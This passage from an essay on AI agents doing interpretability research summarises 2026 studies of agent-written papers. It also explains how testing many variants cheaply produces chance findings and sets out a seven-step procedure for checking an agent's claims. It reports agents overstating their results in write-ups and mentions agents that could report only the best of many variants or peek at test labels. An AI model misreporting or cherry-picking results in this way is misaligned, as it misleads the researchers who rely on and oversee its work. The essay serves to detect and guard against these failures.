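There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems conduct whole interpretability projects, but two studies from 2026 tested them on AI research more generally. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls and separate GPU credits. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference. The agents handled all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

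Both projects involved questions close to interpretability. One was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. The agent tried six hand-designed statistics of the model's internals, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that the internals offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The other project studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agent's main claim favoured its own method, but the claim no longer held once the agent gave a rival steering method the same training budget. The agent ran this test only after an AI reviewer had scored a draft 3 out of 10 and it had begun a round of stronger experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had needed the same kind of comparison to correct their own early positive results. It was just as decisive here, and the agent was able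 to run it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents gave up attractive claims when the results went against them. Their main problem was poor judgement. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped ambitious ideas after tests too small to be informative. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

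The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The study covered only two papers, too few to show much about how often agents fail. But a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report on a more measurable task set by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

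The agents in Epoch AI's study overstated how well their methods worked, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues treated weak negative results as real findings. Checking only for exaggerated successes would miss the second problem, which could lead interpretability researchers to abandon a good method because an agent tested it on 40 examples.

AI reviewers are not yet a dependable safeguard. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated them as acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated those ratings against human decisions. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the tools Kirgis and colleagues used, recommended accepting early drafts that the other reviewers rejected, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*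 (2026) also concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". Human peer review is not fully reliable either. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### How cheap research multiplies chance findings

Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of an SAE classifier, all exactly as good as an ordinary probe. It scores each on a test set where chance shifts the AUROC by about 0.02 (one standard deviation), which is roughly what to expect from 250 positive and 250 negative examples when the true AUROC is 0.8. Some variants will be lucky. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best variant will appear to be better than the probe by

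$$1.87 \times 0.02 \approx 0.037$$

The probe and the 20 variants are equally good classifiers, so each has a 1 in 21 chance of getting the highest score. The best variant therefore beats the probe about 95% of the time.

| Variants tried | Average lead of the best by chance | Chance that one beats the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.023 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.037 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 99% |
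| 1,000 | 0.065 | 99.9% |

Real variants share a test set, so their random errors are partly shared too. If half the variance is shared, the lead from 20 tries falls to about 0.026, but the last column doesn't change. A larger test set also helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many examples. Kantamneni and colleagues' test sets averaged 1,945 examples, which gives a noise level of about 0.01 at the same AUROC. The smallest had only about 100 examples, so its noise level would be closer to 0.045.

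The same problem affects real SAE benchmarks. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner on nine of the measures, so someone who had trained each design once would have been choosing by luck. For automated labelling, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs was 0.016, but that threshold is for a single comparison. With twenty equally good SAEs, nine or ten of the 190 possible pairs would be expected to exceed it by chance.

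Selective reporting is not new, but researchers' time used to limit how many variants they could try. An AI agent can try a hundred over a weekend and may report only one in its summary.

Cheap experiments can also change which ideas people test. Imagine that a test has a 5% chance of passing a useless idea and an 80% chance of passing a good one. When every experiment takes a month, researchers might test only ideas with a one in four chance of being good. Of 1,000 such ideas, 200 good ones and about 38 useless ones pass, so 16% of the successes are false. If testing becomes so cheap that people try everything, and only one idea in 20 is good, then 40 good ideas and about 48 useless ones pass. More than half of the successes are now false, although the test hasn't changed. (The percentages are invented to show the effect.)

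Selective reporting can also happen with whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Agents also make the missing baselines cheaper to run. Both of the main agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They could have afforded much more checking, but lacked the instructions or judgement to do it.

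### A procedure for checking a claim

Suppose an AI agent reports that one SAE latent detects flattery in a chatbot's answers with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe. Picking the best of 20 tries would produce a lead close to 0.04 by luck alone. The following steps would show whether the lead is real.

1. **Fix the task in advance.** Before the agent starts, someone writes down the data, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise the agent can keep looking until it finds a dataset on which the latent wins. The test set must also be large enough to reveal a difference of that size, so that a negative result means something.

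2. **Give both methods the same tuning budget.** If the agent searched through several layers and ways of pooling tokens for the latent, the probe gets the same search. Unequal effort on baselines produced several of the early wins for SAEs, and an agent can create a much larger imbalance in an afternoon.

3. **Add a baseline that reads only the text.** This could be a word-count classifier or a language model asked whether the answer is flattering. If it also scores 0.91, the task is too easy to show that reading activations adds anything, as the bag-of-words result in AxBench suggested for many concepts.

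4. **Run a random control.** The agent repeats the search on a dictionary with random directions, which shows how well the best of many meaningless latents would do. It should also look for the latent in an SAE trained from another seed. If the agent interpreted experiments to reach its conclusion, it should receive shuffled results as well, as in Haklay and colleagues' test.

5. **Choose on validation data and test once.** As in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, only the winner on the validation data goes on to the test set. Its luck doesn't carry over to new examples, so the expected lead of 0.037 drops to zero if the variants are no better than the probe. Someone else should hold the test labels, because an agent with access to them could check its score as often as it liked.

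6. **Report the costs, including failed attempts.** Readers need the number of variants to judge how much of a lead could be luck. They also need the compute and the hours of human help, since a latent that only equals the probe is a poor bargain if somebody first has to train an SAE. The team behind *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* published its agent's plans, code and reviews along with the papers, which makes this kind of accounting possible.

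7. **Pay an independent party to beat the result.** Someone who gains from a better baseline will keep improving it, and may think of a solution outside the original framework, like deleting gendered words from the biographies.

An AI agent could do much of the work in the last step, since building and tuning simple classifiers is mostly engineering. Ideally, it would use a different model from the one that produced the claim, although that doesn't guarantee independence. Claude and GPT-5 had both memorized the Alice and Bob circuit, so a checker from another company can still miss errors that the first system missed.

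### Discoveries that have no baseline

This procedure needs a task that someone can state in advance, and some of the most interesting findings don't start with one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

Once somebody has made such a discovery, though, others can test it. A researcher can write new base64 strings, half of them encoding English and half encoding random bytes, and measure how well the latent distinguishes the two. A probe trained on the same strings may well do better. That would make the probe the better tool from then on, but it wouldn't make the discovery less valuable, since the probe's labels came from it. The forum commenter who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms recommended roughly this division of labour, with supervised methods taking over once there is a hypothesis.

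Testing whether a method is good at making discoveries is harder. Researchers can plant surprises in a model and count how many each method finds for the same money, but they can only plant surprises they have thought of. To compare methods on surprises nobody planted, they can have several systems examine the same model and then test every claim on new data. This gives a fair count of the claims that hold up, but it doesn't show how many important things all the systems missed. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the confirmed claims were worth knowing.
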